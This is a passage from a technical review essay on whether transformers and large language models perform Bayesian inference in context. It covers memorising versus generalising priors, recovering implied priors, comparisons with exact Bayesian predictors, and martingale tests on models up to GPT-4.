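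Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula that could reconcile some of these results. After N examples that all fit a concept, they model the log odds of that concept as

b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log prior odds, γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α discounts later examples. Bayes' rule with independent examples gives α = 0. If α were 0.5, 100 examples would count for only ten times as much as one. A model could then seem unable to learn reversed labels because it hadn't seen enough examples to overcome a strong prior.

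Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B, mainly with examples that led it to adopt an unusual persona. They also shifted the model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations, and held out some vector strengths to test the predictions. The predictions correlated with the model's average behaviour at 0.98, and the results for permuted sentiment labels were similar. This is good evidence that the behaviour has the form of a discounted Bayesian update between two concepts. It is weaker evidence that the update is optimal, because they estimated both the prior and the discount from the model's behaviour rather than from its training text.

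### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, divide in-context learning into task recognition and task learning. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the examples and applying what the model already knows about it, while task learning means learning a new relation between inputs and labels. In GPT-3 and other models of that period, recognition alone gave useful accuracy but didn't improve with larger models or more examples, whereas task learning improved with both. This helps explain why Min and colleagues, who mostly used small models and 16 examples, saw so little effect from the labels. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition is correlated with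 worse in-context learning.

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025), Yang, Cho and Inoue looked for the two abilities inside more recent models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They scored attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between tokens, by how they affected the possible labels. Disabling the top 3% of "recognition" heads cut the share of answers that were permitted labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the top "learning" heads reduced that share only slightly but lowered accuracy by about 30%. The experiment separates knowing the possible labels from choosing the correct one, which is not quite Pan and colleagues' distinction between old tasks and new ones. Choosing the correct label in an ordinary sentiment task counts as learning here, even if the model already knew how to judge sentiment.

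Xie and colleagues describe a form of recognition, since the predictor selects a concept that was present in training. Kossen and colleagues tested learning more directly by asking models which of two people had written each of a set of private messages. The messages could not have been in the training data. All but one of the models did better than guessing.

A Bayesian predictor can do this too if its prior is wide enough. The coin network can predict well for a coin whose exact bias never appeared in training, because the training coins covered the whole range from 0 to 1. A prior over many possible links between writing style and authorship would let a model infer the link for two strangers. The GINC networks, which had only five concepts to learn from, showed no sign of such a wide prior. Success on a new task therefore suggests that a model is closer to a generalising predictor, whose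 prior covers the wider distribution that the training tasks came from, than to a memorising one, whose prior covers only the training tasks.

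## Bayesian with respect to which prior?

A memorising predictor and a generalising one both follow Bayes' rule exactly but can give different probabilities for the same next observation. The claim that a network is Bayesian is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the prior and the likelihood.

Suppose one predictor's prior puts half its weight on a coin that lands heads 20% of the time and half on a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, while another's is uniform over the coin's probability of heads. After a single head they nearly agree. The first gives another head a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the second gives 2/3, or about 0.67. After ten heads in a row, the evidence favours the 80% coin over the 20% coin by about a million to one, so the first predictor gives about 0.80. The second gives 11/12, or about 0.92.

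Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained two small transformers, one on coins from each of these priors, then scored both on the same sequences from 20% and 80% coins. Over 256 predictions, the network trained on just those two coins had a total loss 2.293 bits lower than the other. The difference between the two exact Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits, which matches well within the statistical error, so each network had evidently learned the prior it was trained on.

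The likelihood can matter as much as the prior. Suppose two predictors start with equal weight on a coin that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. The first assumes that the coin never changes, and the second assumes that a dealer swaps it for the other coin with probability 0.1 before each flip. After ten heads and then three tails, the first predictor gives heads a probability of 0.80 on the next flip, while the second gives 0.31.

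### The memorising and generalising predictors

In many experiments the designer draws a finite set of tasks τ₁, …, τ_K once, from a wider distribution w(τ), and trains the network on those tasks only. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, compare such networks with two predictors:

M(xₜ | x₍<t₎) = Σ P(τᵢ | x₍<t₎) P(xₜ | x₍<t₎, τᵢ), summed over the K training tasks

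G(xₜ | x₍<t₎) = ∫ p(τ | x₍<t₎) P(xₜ | x₍<t₎, τ) dτ, over all tasks in the wider distribution

The memorising predictor M puts prior weight 1/K on each training task, and the generalising predictor G uses the prior w(τ). If the designer had drawn two coins from the uniform distribution and got 20% and 80%, M and G would be the two coin predictors above.

M is optimal for the sequences in training, and G is optimal for sequences from newly drawn tasks. The difference between M and G shrinks as K grows, because a large random sample of coins resembles the distribution it came from.

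### In-context linear regression

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) asked which of the two predictors a transformer would come to resemble. Each task was a list of eight coefficients, β. Each example paired an input x, also eight numbers, with a target y = β·x + noise, where β·x means multiplying the matching entries and adding the products, and the noise had variance σ² = 0.25. The transformer saw sequences of up to 16 examples of one task and predicted each target from the examples before it. Raventós and colleagues drew K coefficient lists from a standard normal distribution and kept them fixed throughout training, but gave every sequence fresh inputs and noise.

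They trained the network on squared error, so the best prediction is the posterior mean. For a prior over the K training tasks, this means predicting with

β̂ = Σ aᵢ βᵢ, where aᵢ is proportional to exp(−Sᵢ/2σ²)

Here Sᵢ is the total squared error that βᵢ makes on the examples so far, and the weights aᵢ add up to 1. Raventós and colleagues call this the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. For the normal prior over all possible tasks, the posterior mean is ridge regression:

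β̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs so far, y lists their targets, and I is the identity matrix. Without the σ²I term, the estimate would be ordinary least squares. The term pulls the estimate towards zero, the centre of the prior.

An example with a single coefficient shows how much the two estimates can differ. Suppose the training tasks were β = −1 and β = 0.5, and a new task with β = 1 produces the example x = 1, y = 1. Ridge regression estimates 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and approaches 1 with more examples. The memorising estimate is about 0.5 and cannot exceed 0.5 however many examples there are, because it is a weighted average of −1 and 0.5.

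With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error was close to the memorising estimator's, very low on training tasks and high on new ones. With more tasks, the transformer became more like ridge regression. To see where this change would end, Raventós and colleagues trained the network on more sequences while holding the number of tasks fixed. Up to 2¹⁴ tasks (16,384), extra training moved its predictions towards the memorising estimator's, as one would expect. From 2¹⁵ tasks (32,768), extra training moved them towards ridge regression's instead. The task-diversity threshold lies between these two values. Just above it, the network did as well as ridge regression on new tasks, while the memorising estimator did significantly worse.

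The threshold depends on the set-up. It was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks for a smaller transformer, and it roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled.

They called the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because the memorising estimator minimises the training loss at every finite K. With 2¹⁵ tasks, the transformer had trained on each task about 3,900 times, yet its training loss was still higher than the memorising estimator's. They also tested whether the transformer was memorising the tasks but could store them only imprecisely. They replaced each task in the memorising prior with a narrow normal distribution, choosing the width that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still beat the resulting estimator. When they drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the transformer learned the optimal estimator for that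 distribution instead of ridge regression.

Ridge regression is also a Bayesian predictor, with the normal distribution as its prior. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) repeated the experiment in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, and describe their networks as agreeing with one Bayesian predictor up to 64 tasks and with the other from 4,096 tasks. They call the deviation from Bayesian inference "apparent". Wurgaft and colleagues likewise treat both predictors as Bayesian under different priors. They found the same two patterns in networks that predicted balls drawn from urns and in networks that classified noisy items.

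The reply describes the predictions correctly, but it gives up the simplest explanation of why a network should be Bayesian at all. The proof that training favours the Bayesian predictor concerns the distribution of the training sequences, which contains only K tasks. It gives no reason to expect ridge regression, so the reply needs a further explanation of why networks move between the two predictors, and that explanation must include the limits on the network and its training. The reply also doesn't account for Panwar and colleagues' networks between 128 and 2,048 tasks, which agreed with neither predictor.

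### Is every predictor Bayesian for some prior?

If a network counts as Bayesian whichever of two priors it matches, a sceptic may ask what happens when neither fits. Could a defender just look for a third? The sceptic's argument is that one always exists:

1. After any past, a sequence predictor gives probabilities for the next symbol that add up to 1. Multiplying these along a sequence gives the probability of the whole sequence. By the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, all these probabilities fit together into a single distribution over endless sequences. Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian predictive inference without a prior*, rely on this to write down prediction rules directly, without choosing a prior.
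2. Any such distribution can serve as a prior. Treat each endless sequence as a separate hypothesis, which says exactly what will happen at every step, and weight the hypotheses by the distribution. Each new symbol eliminates the sequences that it contradicts. Averaging over the survivors gives back the original predictor's output, exactly.
3. So for any network, whatever it predicts, there is a prior and a likelihood that make it perfectly Bayesian.
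4. A claim that is compatible with every possible set of predictions excludes nothing.

The argument is correct, but its second step must be free to use any prior. Consider a predictor that commits the gambler's fallacy and gives heads a probability of 0.1 after ten heads in a row. Some prior fits it, for example one that favours machines built to compensate for long runs. No prior over coins with a fixed bias fits it, because each head shifts weight towards coins that land heads more often, so the predicted probability of another head can't fall during an unbroken run of heads.

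Restricting the class of sources therefore gives the claim that a predictor is Bayesian some content, even if the prior stays free. For example, by de Finetti's theorem, a predictor is Bayesian for some prior over coins with a fixed bias if and only if it treats the flips as exchangeable. An experimenter can refute the claim by finding two orderings of the same flips to which the predictor gives different joint probabilities.

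Showing that a network predicts well does little to show that it has any particular prior. *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors* (2018) proves that, for any class of sources and any predictor, some prior over the class yields a Bayesian predictor nearly as good. Its extra loss on those sources grows at most logarithmically with the number of predictions, so the average extra loss per prediction goes to zero. The complete class theorem, an older result restated in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), is similar but applies to decisions in general. Call a rule admissible if no other rule does at least as well on every source and better on some. Under certain technical conditions, every admissible rule is Bayesian for some prior or is a limit of such rules. The 2018 result covers only sources in the class. When the true source may lie outside it, in some cases every prior over the class leads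 to predictions far worse than the best achievable, according to *Things Bayes can't do* (2016).

A stronger remedy is to fix the prior before looking at the network's predictions, as Raventós and colleagues did with both of their priors. Feder and Urbanke test a prior fixed in this way under conditions that were absent from training. In one experiment, each of 64 symbols stood for a pair of values, and the two values changed independently of each other. After training, they shuffled the labels, so that the two values were no longer independent under the original labeling. A Bayesian predictor with the training prior can't represent the new source, so its loss should stay above that of a predictor given the true source, however long the sequence gets. In one setting, they calculated that this gap would stay at 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the measured gap was 2.299 bits for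 the Bayesian predictor and 2.309 for the transformer. A network that had learned to adapt to the shuffled labels would have failed this test, because its loss would have been lower than the Bayesian predictor's.

Another of their tests is less specific. They replaced the rules for one or both values partway through a sequence, and the prior implied that changing both would raise the loss twice as much as changing one. The predicted increase was 0.345 bits, and the transformer's was 0.350. But as they point out, any predictor that handles the two values separately and in the same way would show this doubling.

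### Recovering a prior from predictions

If nobody can write down a network's training distribution, the prior has to be estimated from the network's behaviour. Showing that this prior fits the same predictions it was estimated from does not answer the sceptic's argument. The estimate is informative if the prior also predicts behaviour that was not used to estimate it.

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, use a method called predictive Monte Carlo to estimate a network's implied prior. For the coin network, the method starts with an empty input, draws a flip at random from the network's prediction, adds it to the input, and repeats this to build a long run. The share of heads in the run counts as one draw from the implied prior, and many runs show the prior's shape. Nearly every long run would end up close to 20% or 80% heads with the two-coin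 prior, while every share would be equally likely with the uniform prior. Starting from real flips instead of an empty input gives draws from the implied posterior. Aswadi, Ma and Wei tried this on a transformer trained with the uniform prior, starting from 32 flips that included five heads. The results closely matched the exact posterior, whose mean is 6/34, or about 0.18.

The method works because, in an endless exchangeable sequence, the long-run share of heads is the hidden bias. It also reveals more about the prior than a single prediction can. A predictor whose prior puts all its weight on a fair coin and one whose prior is split evenly between biases of 20% and 80% both give heads a probability of 0.5. If the next flip is heads, the first stays at 0.5 and the second moves to 0.68, so their generated runs differ. Aswadi and colleagues stress that different posteriors can give identical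 predictions. For coins, this is true of one prediction or a few, but two priors that give the same predictions after every possible sequence of flips must be the same.

They applied the method to urns, linear regression and Markov chains (sources in which the next symbol depends on the current one). With only four to eight training tasks, the implied priors matched the memorising prior. As the number of tasks grew, the implied posteriors moved towards the generalising one. For urns, the posteriors revealed this shift at a prompt length where comparing the predictions directly did not.

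When the network trained on eight tasks was given regression examples from outside those tasks, its implied posterior matched neither reference. Aswadi and colleagues don't know whether the network really departed from both or the method failed. The method works only if the sequences that the network generates become exchangeable in the long run. Attempts to check related conditions, including variants of the martingale property, have been inconclusive for at least one large network.

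Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a method from psychology to GPT-4. They told the model how many heads came up in ten flips and asked how many to expect in 100. They used the answer as the coin's bias, simulated ten new flips with it, and asked again. They ran 100 of these chains for 12 rounds each. If the model's answers are random draws from its posterior, each chain gradually approaches the model's prior wherever it starts, and once the bias in one round follows the prior, the bias in the next round does too. This is a form of Gibbs sampling, a standard way of drawing from a distribution that is hard to sample directly.

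For coins, the answers piled up near 0% and 100% heads, much as they do in similar experiments with people. It would be odd for a model to expect most coins to be almost completely biased. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers another explanation. Suppose the model always gives the best-fitting answer, so that seven heads in ten becomes 70 in 100. The simulated flips still vary at random, so sooner or later a round produces ten heads or none, and every later round repeats that result. The two peaks would then come from the procedure and would not be evidence about a prior.

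The best-fit explanation predicts that the share of chains that end at 100% heads will equal the share of heads at the start, whereas the results of true Gibbs sampling eventually stop depending on the starting point. When Cui and Yu varied the start, GPT-4o mini behaved as the best-fit explanation predicts. Two Claude models and a Llama model each ended in the same place from every start, and none of them showed the two peaks. Cui and Yu did not test the original GPT-4, but its coin prior now looks doubtful. The lifespan prior looks more reliable. In the lifespan task, the model predicts how long a man of a given age will live, and the next round draws a new age at random from within that lifespan. Every model Cui and Yu tested gave similar results from different starts.

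However, a model's estimates can stop depending on the starting value without matching its prior. For example, if a model with a uniform prior always reported its posterior mean, its estimates would settle into a distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.22 wherever they started, whereas the prior's is 0.29.

A recovered prior is more convincing if it also matches the model's behaviour in other settings. *AutoElicit* (2024) checks whether the prior that a language model states when asked matches the one implied by its in-context predictions. In another check, Zhu and Griffiths used samples of 16 DNA fragments to recover GPT-4's prior for how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off, then used that prior to predict the model's judgments for samples of 8, 16 and 32 fragments. For proteins that switch the gene on, the typical error was 0.19 with the recovered prior and 0.21 with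 a uniform one. For proteins that switch it off, the recovered prior's predictions correlated better with the judgments (0.79 against 0.72), but their typical error was slightly larger (0.27 against 0.26). These differences are small, so the judgments are only weak evidence for the recovered prior over a uniform one.

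## Measuring a trained network against an exact Bayesian predictor

If experimenters choose the prior themselves, and the source is simple enough that they can compute the exact posterior predictive, they can compare it directly with the network's output after every sequence. They don't need to recover the prior from the network's answers.

### Loss, divergence and entropy

The most direct measure is the gap to Bayes, the average KL divergence between the posterior predictive and the network's prediction. This gap equals the network's expected log loss minus the Bayesian predictor's, so Feder and Urbanke estimate it by running both predictors on the same sequences and taking the difference in log loss.

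The two quantities are sure to be equal only if the test sequences come from the training distribution. Suppose a network trained on coins of every bias always gives heads a probability of 0.5. After one head, the Bayesian predictor with the uniform prior gives heads 2/3, and the network's gap is 0.08 bits. But if the experimenter tests only fair coins, the network's expected loss is 1 bit and the Bayesian predictor's is 1.085 bits, so the measured gap is negative. Equal losses on such a test also don't imply equal predictions. On a fair coin, a predictor that gives heads 0.6 and one that gives heads 0.4 both have an expected loss of 1.03 bits.

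Another common measure is the entropy error. The entropy of a prediction measures how uncertain it is, and is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The entropy error is the absolute difference between the entropy of the network's prediction and that of the posterior predictive, averaged over positions. It tests whether the network is as confident as the Bayesian predictor, but not whether it favors the same outcome. If the Bayesian predictor gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the network gives it 0.2, both predictions have an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the entropy error is zero even though the KL divergence is 1.2 bits.

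The coin example shows that a model can match the exact Bayesian predictor's entropy at every position without performing correct Bayesian inference. This contradicts Agarwal and colleagues, who use entropy error throughout and write that a model performs correct Bayesian inference if and only if its entropy matches at every position.

### Twenty symbols and a secret pairing

Agarwal and colleagues test networks on small artificial tasks with a known exact answer, which they call Bayesian wind tunnels. In the first task, each sequence has a new random bijection that pairs each of 20 input symbols with a different one of 20 outputs. The network sees inputs with their outputs, one pair at a time, and must predict the output for the next input. Since no input repeats, the earlier pairs only rule out the outputs already used, and the Bayesian predictor assigns equal probability to the rest.

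The uncertainty starts at log₂(20), or 4.32 bits. Once ten pairs are known, ten outputs remain and the uncertainty is log₂(10), or 3.32 bits. The formula in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) shows that the uncertainty falls in unequal steps, although Agarwal and colleagues describe it as falling by one bit with each pair. The first pair removes only log₂(20/19), or 0.07 bits, while the pair that cuts the remaining outputs from two to one removes a full bit.

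Agarwal and colleagues chose this task to rule out memorisation. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, and they put the number in training at 100,000. The chance that any of the 2,000 test pairings had appeared in training is below one in ten billion. This excludes stored answers, but it leaves room for a very simple rule. A network can match the Bayesian predictor exactly by keeping a list of used outputs, without remembering which input went with which. (The paper also describes the uncertainty dropping to nearly zero when an input reappears. That would require looking up the earlier pair, but it conflicts with the statement that inputs never repeat.)

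A six-layer transformer with 2.67 million weights had an average entropy error of 0.003 bits. Agarwal and colleagues wrongly describe this as smaller than the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic, which is around a millionth of a bit. The match is still close. After ten pairs, a network that failed to rule out one used output, and so spread its probability evenly over 11 symbols instead of ten, would have an error of 0.14 bits.

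Entropy is a better measure here than it is for coins. If a network gives no probability to the ten used outputs, its entropy can reach 3.32 bits only if it spreads its probability evenly over the other ten, so a network with nearly that entropy must be nearly right. But a network that spread its probability evenly over the ten used outputs instead would also have an entropy of 3.32 bits, and its log loss would be infinite. Using entropy therefore requires a separate check that the network avoids the used outputs.

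They also trained a feed-forward network with about the same number of weights, and its error was 1.85 bits. They conclude that the task requires attention, the operation by which a transformer gathers information from earlier positions. The comparison is less convincing because a predictor that ignored the past and always gave equal probability to all 20 symbols would have an error of only about 1.1 bits. The feed-forward network's larger error suggests that something went wrong in its training or in the measurement, whatever the limits of its architecture.

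### Tracking a hidden state

The second task uses hidden Markov models with five hidden states and five visible symbols. Each sequence comes from a new model and opens with a header that encodes that model's transition and emission probabilities, so the network only has to infer the current hidden state.

The forward algorithm computes the exact answer by updating the belief state in two steps for each flip. For the dealer who swaps between the 80% and 20% coins with probability 0.1 before each flip, suppose the belief that the 80% coin is in use is 0.8. Allowing for a swap lowers it to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the next flip is heads, Bayes' rule raises it to (0.74 × 0.8)/(0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2), or about 0.92.

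A transformer's average entropy error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 observations, the length used in training. Training from five different random starts gave nearly the same errors.

The significance of this result depends on the training labels. Agarwal and colleagues describe the supervised target at each position as the posterior over the current hidden state, but they don't specify the labels. If the labels were exact posteriors from the forward algorithm, the result would show that a transformer can learn to reproduce the algorithm's output from worked answers, but not that training on prediction leads to it. If the labels were the actual hidden states, the proof that log loss favours the posterior applies, though the network would still have had information that a language model never gets. The error is 40 times smaller than on the much simpler bijection task, which is consistent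 with training on exact posteriors but doesn't prove it.

They also shuffled the names of the hidden states and found that the error did not change. This check adds little, because they had drawn the probabilities in a way that treats all five states alike, so a shuffled model is just as likely to appear in training as the original. Entropy also doesn't depend on the names of the states, so a network that gave the right probabilities to the wrong states would pass the check.

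They then tested the transformer on longer sequences. Its average error was 0.0125 bits over 30 observations and 0.0288 bits over 50. The error seems to jump soon after position 20, the training length, and then grow slowly. A transformer that reads from left to right makes the same first 20 predictions however long the sequence is. If the error on those stayed at 0.000075 bits, the error on the next ten must have averaged about 0.037 bits, roughly 500 times as much. Over the last 20 of the 50 positions, it averaged about 0.053 bits. The paper instead reports a smooth increase with no break at position 20, and takes this as strong evidence that the network learned a general step-by-step algorithm. The error does remain far below the feed-forward network's 0.40 bits, so whatever the transformer learned carries over in part to longer sequences.

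A second transformer, with attention switched off in its top two layers, had an error of only 0.0016 bits at the training length of 20 observations. Its error rose to 0.56 bits at 30 observations and 1.79 bits at 50. For comparison, a uniform guess over five states has an entropy of 2.32 bits. Both transformers would appear Bayesian if tested only on sequences of 20.

### Which architectures match

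The other two tasks were regression and associative recall, in which the network sees a list of paired items and must supply the partner of one of them. Agarwal and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, feed-forward networks and Mamba, a newer recurrent design in which the current input controls what the memory keeps. Leaving out regression, the results were:

| Network | Bijections | Hidden Markov models (entropy error) | Associative recall (accuracy) |
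|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | matches | 0.049 bits | 100% |
| Mamba | matches | 0.024 bits | 97.8% |
| LSTM | matches | fails | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward | fails | about 0.40 bits | fails |

They explain the pattern by the kind of memory each task requires. For bijections, a network only has to accumulate evidence, and 20 yes-or-no entries are enough to record which outputs have been used. For hidden Markov models, it has to revise its belief as the source changes. For recall, it has to find one earlier item by its content. A transformer can do this directly because it keeps all the earlier items available. Mamba has to fit them into a fixed-size memory, and it needed 2.5 times as much training to reach 97.8%. The LSTM reached 0.5%, which is no better than guessing.

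The architecture plausibly explains the recall result. The ranking on hidden Markov models is much less reliable. Mamba's error is half that of the transformer in the table, but the transformer described earlier, which is about the same size, had an error several hundred times smaller than either. The training set-up evidently matters more here than whether the network is Mamba or a transformer.

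The LSTM's failure also doesn't generalise to all sources of this kind. On the hidden Markov models of Xie and colleagues' GINC dataset, the LSTM was more accurate than every transformer. Agarwal and colleagues say they compared what each architecture achieved under their training, not what it could achieve.

### Earlier comparisons with an exact answer

Agarwal and colleagues present their work as the first empirical proof that transformers can realise exact Bayesian posteriors, and say that rigorous verification had been impossible. They are right that verification is difficult for natural text, but other researchers had for years been comparing trained networks with exact Bayesian predictors on artificial data.

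*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced prior-data fitted networks and tested them on Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which a function's values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution, so the exact prediction is easy to compute. Suppose the values at two inputs each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8. If the first value is 1, the second has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. With more known values, the calculation needs matrices, but the answer is still exact.

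The network had to learn this from samples alone. It divided the range of possible values into narrow intervals and gave each a probability, so it could represent a whole distribution as a bar chart. Its means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. On datasets of up to 2,000 examples, its log loss also came very close to the exact predictor's, and got closer with more training. Log loss tests the whole predicted distribution, so in this respect a match in log loss is stronger evidence than a match in entropy.

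Müller and colleagues built one part of the Bayesian behaviour into the network, which had to learn the rest in training. They left out the positional encodings that mark each item's place in a transformer's input, so the order of the examples could not affect the prediction.

They also drew the settings of the Gaussian process, such as how smooth its functions are, at random. No formula gives the exact prediction in that case. The network had a lower loss than two standard approximations and was over 200 times faster. A lower loss means a smaller gap, so the network was closer to the exact prediction than either approximation, but how close is unknown.

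*Learning Universal Predictors* compares networks with an exact predictor for binary sequences in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. After a 1, for instance, the next symbol might depend on that 1 alone, while after a 0 it might also depend on the two symbols before that 0. The exact predictor, context tree weighting, computes the Bayesian average over all such rules that look back no further than a chosen number of symbols. On 6,000 new sequences of 256 symbols, the training length, the largest transformer matched this average and the largest LSTM came close. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. A transformer's success at two and a half times its training length in Agarwal and colleagues' test therefore does not show that transformers will succeed on other sources or at greater lengths.

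The same paper credits three still earlier studies with showing that meta-training can lead networks to Bayesian inference: one by Ortega and colleagues, one by Mikulik and colleagues (2020) on LSTMs, and one by Genewein, Delétang and colleagues on sources that change over time. Agarwal and colleagues' contribution is narrower. They tested several architectures on the same tasks, measured the error at each position in bits, and looked inside the networks for a mechanism.

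### Random programs and posteriors over parameters

The main experiment in *Learning Universal Predictors* trained networks on a much broader source, the output of random programs. The programs were written in a language with seven instructions, and each ran for 1,000 steps. The Bayesian ideal for this kind of data is Solomonoff induction, which averages over all programs that could have produced the output so far and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer can calculate it exactly, because some programs never stop and no general method can identify them all.

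Instead, the comparison used an upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss, based on the prior probability of the program that produced the output, after removing its useless instructions. All the networks had a lower loss than the bound. This is an achievement, since the bound uses the program and the networks never saw it, but it doesn't show that they match the ideal predictor.

Suppose only two programs could produce a certain output, with prior probabilities of 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻²¹. The first program alone gives an upper bound of 20 bits on the loss. The ideal predictor counts both programs, so its loss is about 19.4 bits. A network with a loss of 19.8 bits would be below the bound but still worse than the ideal predictor. When many programs produce the same output, the bound can be much looser. The same paper calls the bound loose and says there is no guarantee that its networks imitate Solomonoff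 induction.

These comparisons all concern predictions about data, but a network can also learn to output a posterior over the source's parameters if its training examples include the true parameters. Agarwal and colleagues cite such results for generalised linear models, which predict an outcome from a weighted sum of inputs, and for latent factor models, which explain many measurements by a few hidden quantities. The networks did about as well as exact methods that require a lot of computation. These results provide information about hidden quantities that predictions alone cannot, because different posteriors can give the same prediction. But they depend on the designer choosing the hidden quantities and including their true values in the training data, which does not happen when a network is trained only on sequences.

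### What a close match supports

A small gap between a network and the Bayesian predictor is better evidence when other sensible predictors would have a large one. After 7,000 heads in 10,000 flips, the Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior and a predictor that uses the best-fitting coin both give heads a probability of about 0.700, so a network that matches one also matches the other. *Universal priors* (2026) avoids this problem by testing on sources where the exact Bayesian estimator did not perform uniformly well. The transformer was much closer to that estimator than the estimator was to the best achievable result, so it must have reproduced many of the estimator's errors, which being good at the task would not explain.

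Comparing a network with a weaker Bayesian predictor can also help. On one source with a hidden structure, Feder and Urbanke's two-layer transformers ended up closer in loss to a Bayesian predictor that ignored the structure than to the one that used it.

With such controls, a close match in log loss supports the claim that the network gives nearly the same probabilities as the Bayesian predictor with the stated prior on sequences like those tested. This claim is only about the network's inputs and outputs, but it lets us use the Bayesian predictor to forecast the network's behaviour on similar sequences. On longer sequences, the match can fail badly, as it did for the transformer without attention in its top layers.

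The claim also doesn't specify how the network computes its predictions, a limitation Feder and Urbanke acknowledge in their own results. In the bijection task, one program could list all 2.4 × 10¹⁸ pairings, delete those that conflict with the evidence, and average the predictions of the rest. Another could cross off the used outputs and divide the probability evenly among the others. Both programs would make identical predictions after every sequence, so we couldn't distinguish them by measuring loss, divergence or entropy.

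## Testing large language models when their prior is unknown

Without knowing a large language model's prior, we can't compute the exact Bayesian prediction and compare the model's prediction with it. But a Bayesian predictor's predictions must be consistent with one another, and some of the rules for consistency hold for a wide class of priors. We can check whether the model follows those rules using only its answers.

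### Exchangeability and the martingale property

Flips of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias are exchangeable, since reordering them never changes their joint probability. De Finetti's theorem gives the converse. If an endless sequence of flips is exchangeable, there is a distribution π over biases θ such that any particular run of h heads and t tails has probability

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ π(dθ)

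A predictor that treats the flips as exchangeable is therefore Bayesian for some prior, even if that prior appears nowhere in its program.

There are too many reorderings to check them all, so researchers test a consequence. Swapping the next flip with the one after it must not change anything, so both must have the same probability of heads given the flips so far. We get the probability for the later flip by averaging over the two ways the next flip could land. If p is the current probability of heads, p_H the probability after one more head and p_T the probability after one more tail, then

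p = p × p_H + (1 − p) × p_T

If a model generates a coin flip from its own prediction and adds it to the input, its next prediction may be higher or lower. The martingale property requires the next prediction to equal the current one on average, because a made-up flip contains no information about the coin.

The Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior passes this test. After one head, it gives heads a probability of 2/3. This becomes 3/4 if the next flip is a head and 1/2 if it is a tail, and the average weighted by the predictor's own probabilities is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Suppose another model makes the same predictions, except that it gives heads a probability of 0.8 after two heads. Its average is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.70, which is higher than its current prediction of 2/3, so no prior over the coin's bias could produce its predictions.

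Passing a test of the martingale property is weaker evidence that a model is Bayesian than failing is evidence that it isn't. For example, a predictor might start by giving heads a probability of 0.5, then move a fifth of the way towards 1 after each heads and towards 0 after each tails. Its moves up and down cancel on average under its own predictions, so it has the martingale property. But it gives heads a probability of 0.48 after heads then tails, and 0.52 after tails then heads. It gives recent flips more weight, which no predictor for a fixed coin should do.

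### The martingale test on models up to GPT-4

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applies this test to the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in fewer conditions, GPT-4. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

They used three artificial datasets. The first was coin flips, written as ones and zeros, with 30%, 50% or 70% ones. The second was draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1. The third was a list of patient records in which 70% of patients with a fever had a certain disease, compared with 30% of those without a fever. For the coins and the normal draws, a model was given 20, 50 or 100 observations and then generated 200 continuations of either half or twice that length. The patient experiment used 80 continuations.

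Their main statistic is the average of the first half of each continuation minus the average of the second half. Another tests whether each generated value is as closely related to the next value as to one further on. They ran the same procedure on an exact Bayesian predictor to find the range of results that chance allows. The predictor's prior hardly affected this range. After 50 flips, replacing the uniform prior with a very lopsided one changed it by about 0.0001.

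Most models stayed within the range on short continuations of coin flips, though GPT-4 often didn't. Violations were more common on long continuations. When Falck and colleagues had the open models generate ten times as many flips as they had seen, the share of ones kept rising. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on normal draws with a mean of −1, even on short continuations. GPT-3.5's draws had a variance of 0.71, but a Bayesian predictor that knows the variance is 1 must produce draws with a variance of at least 1, because it is also uncertain about the mean. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the patient records.

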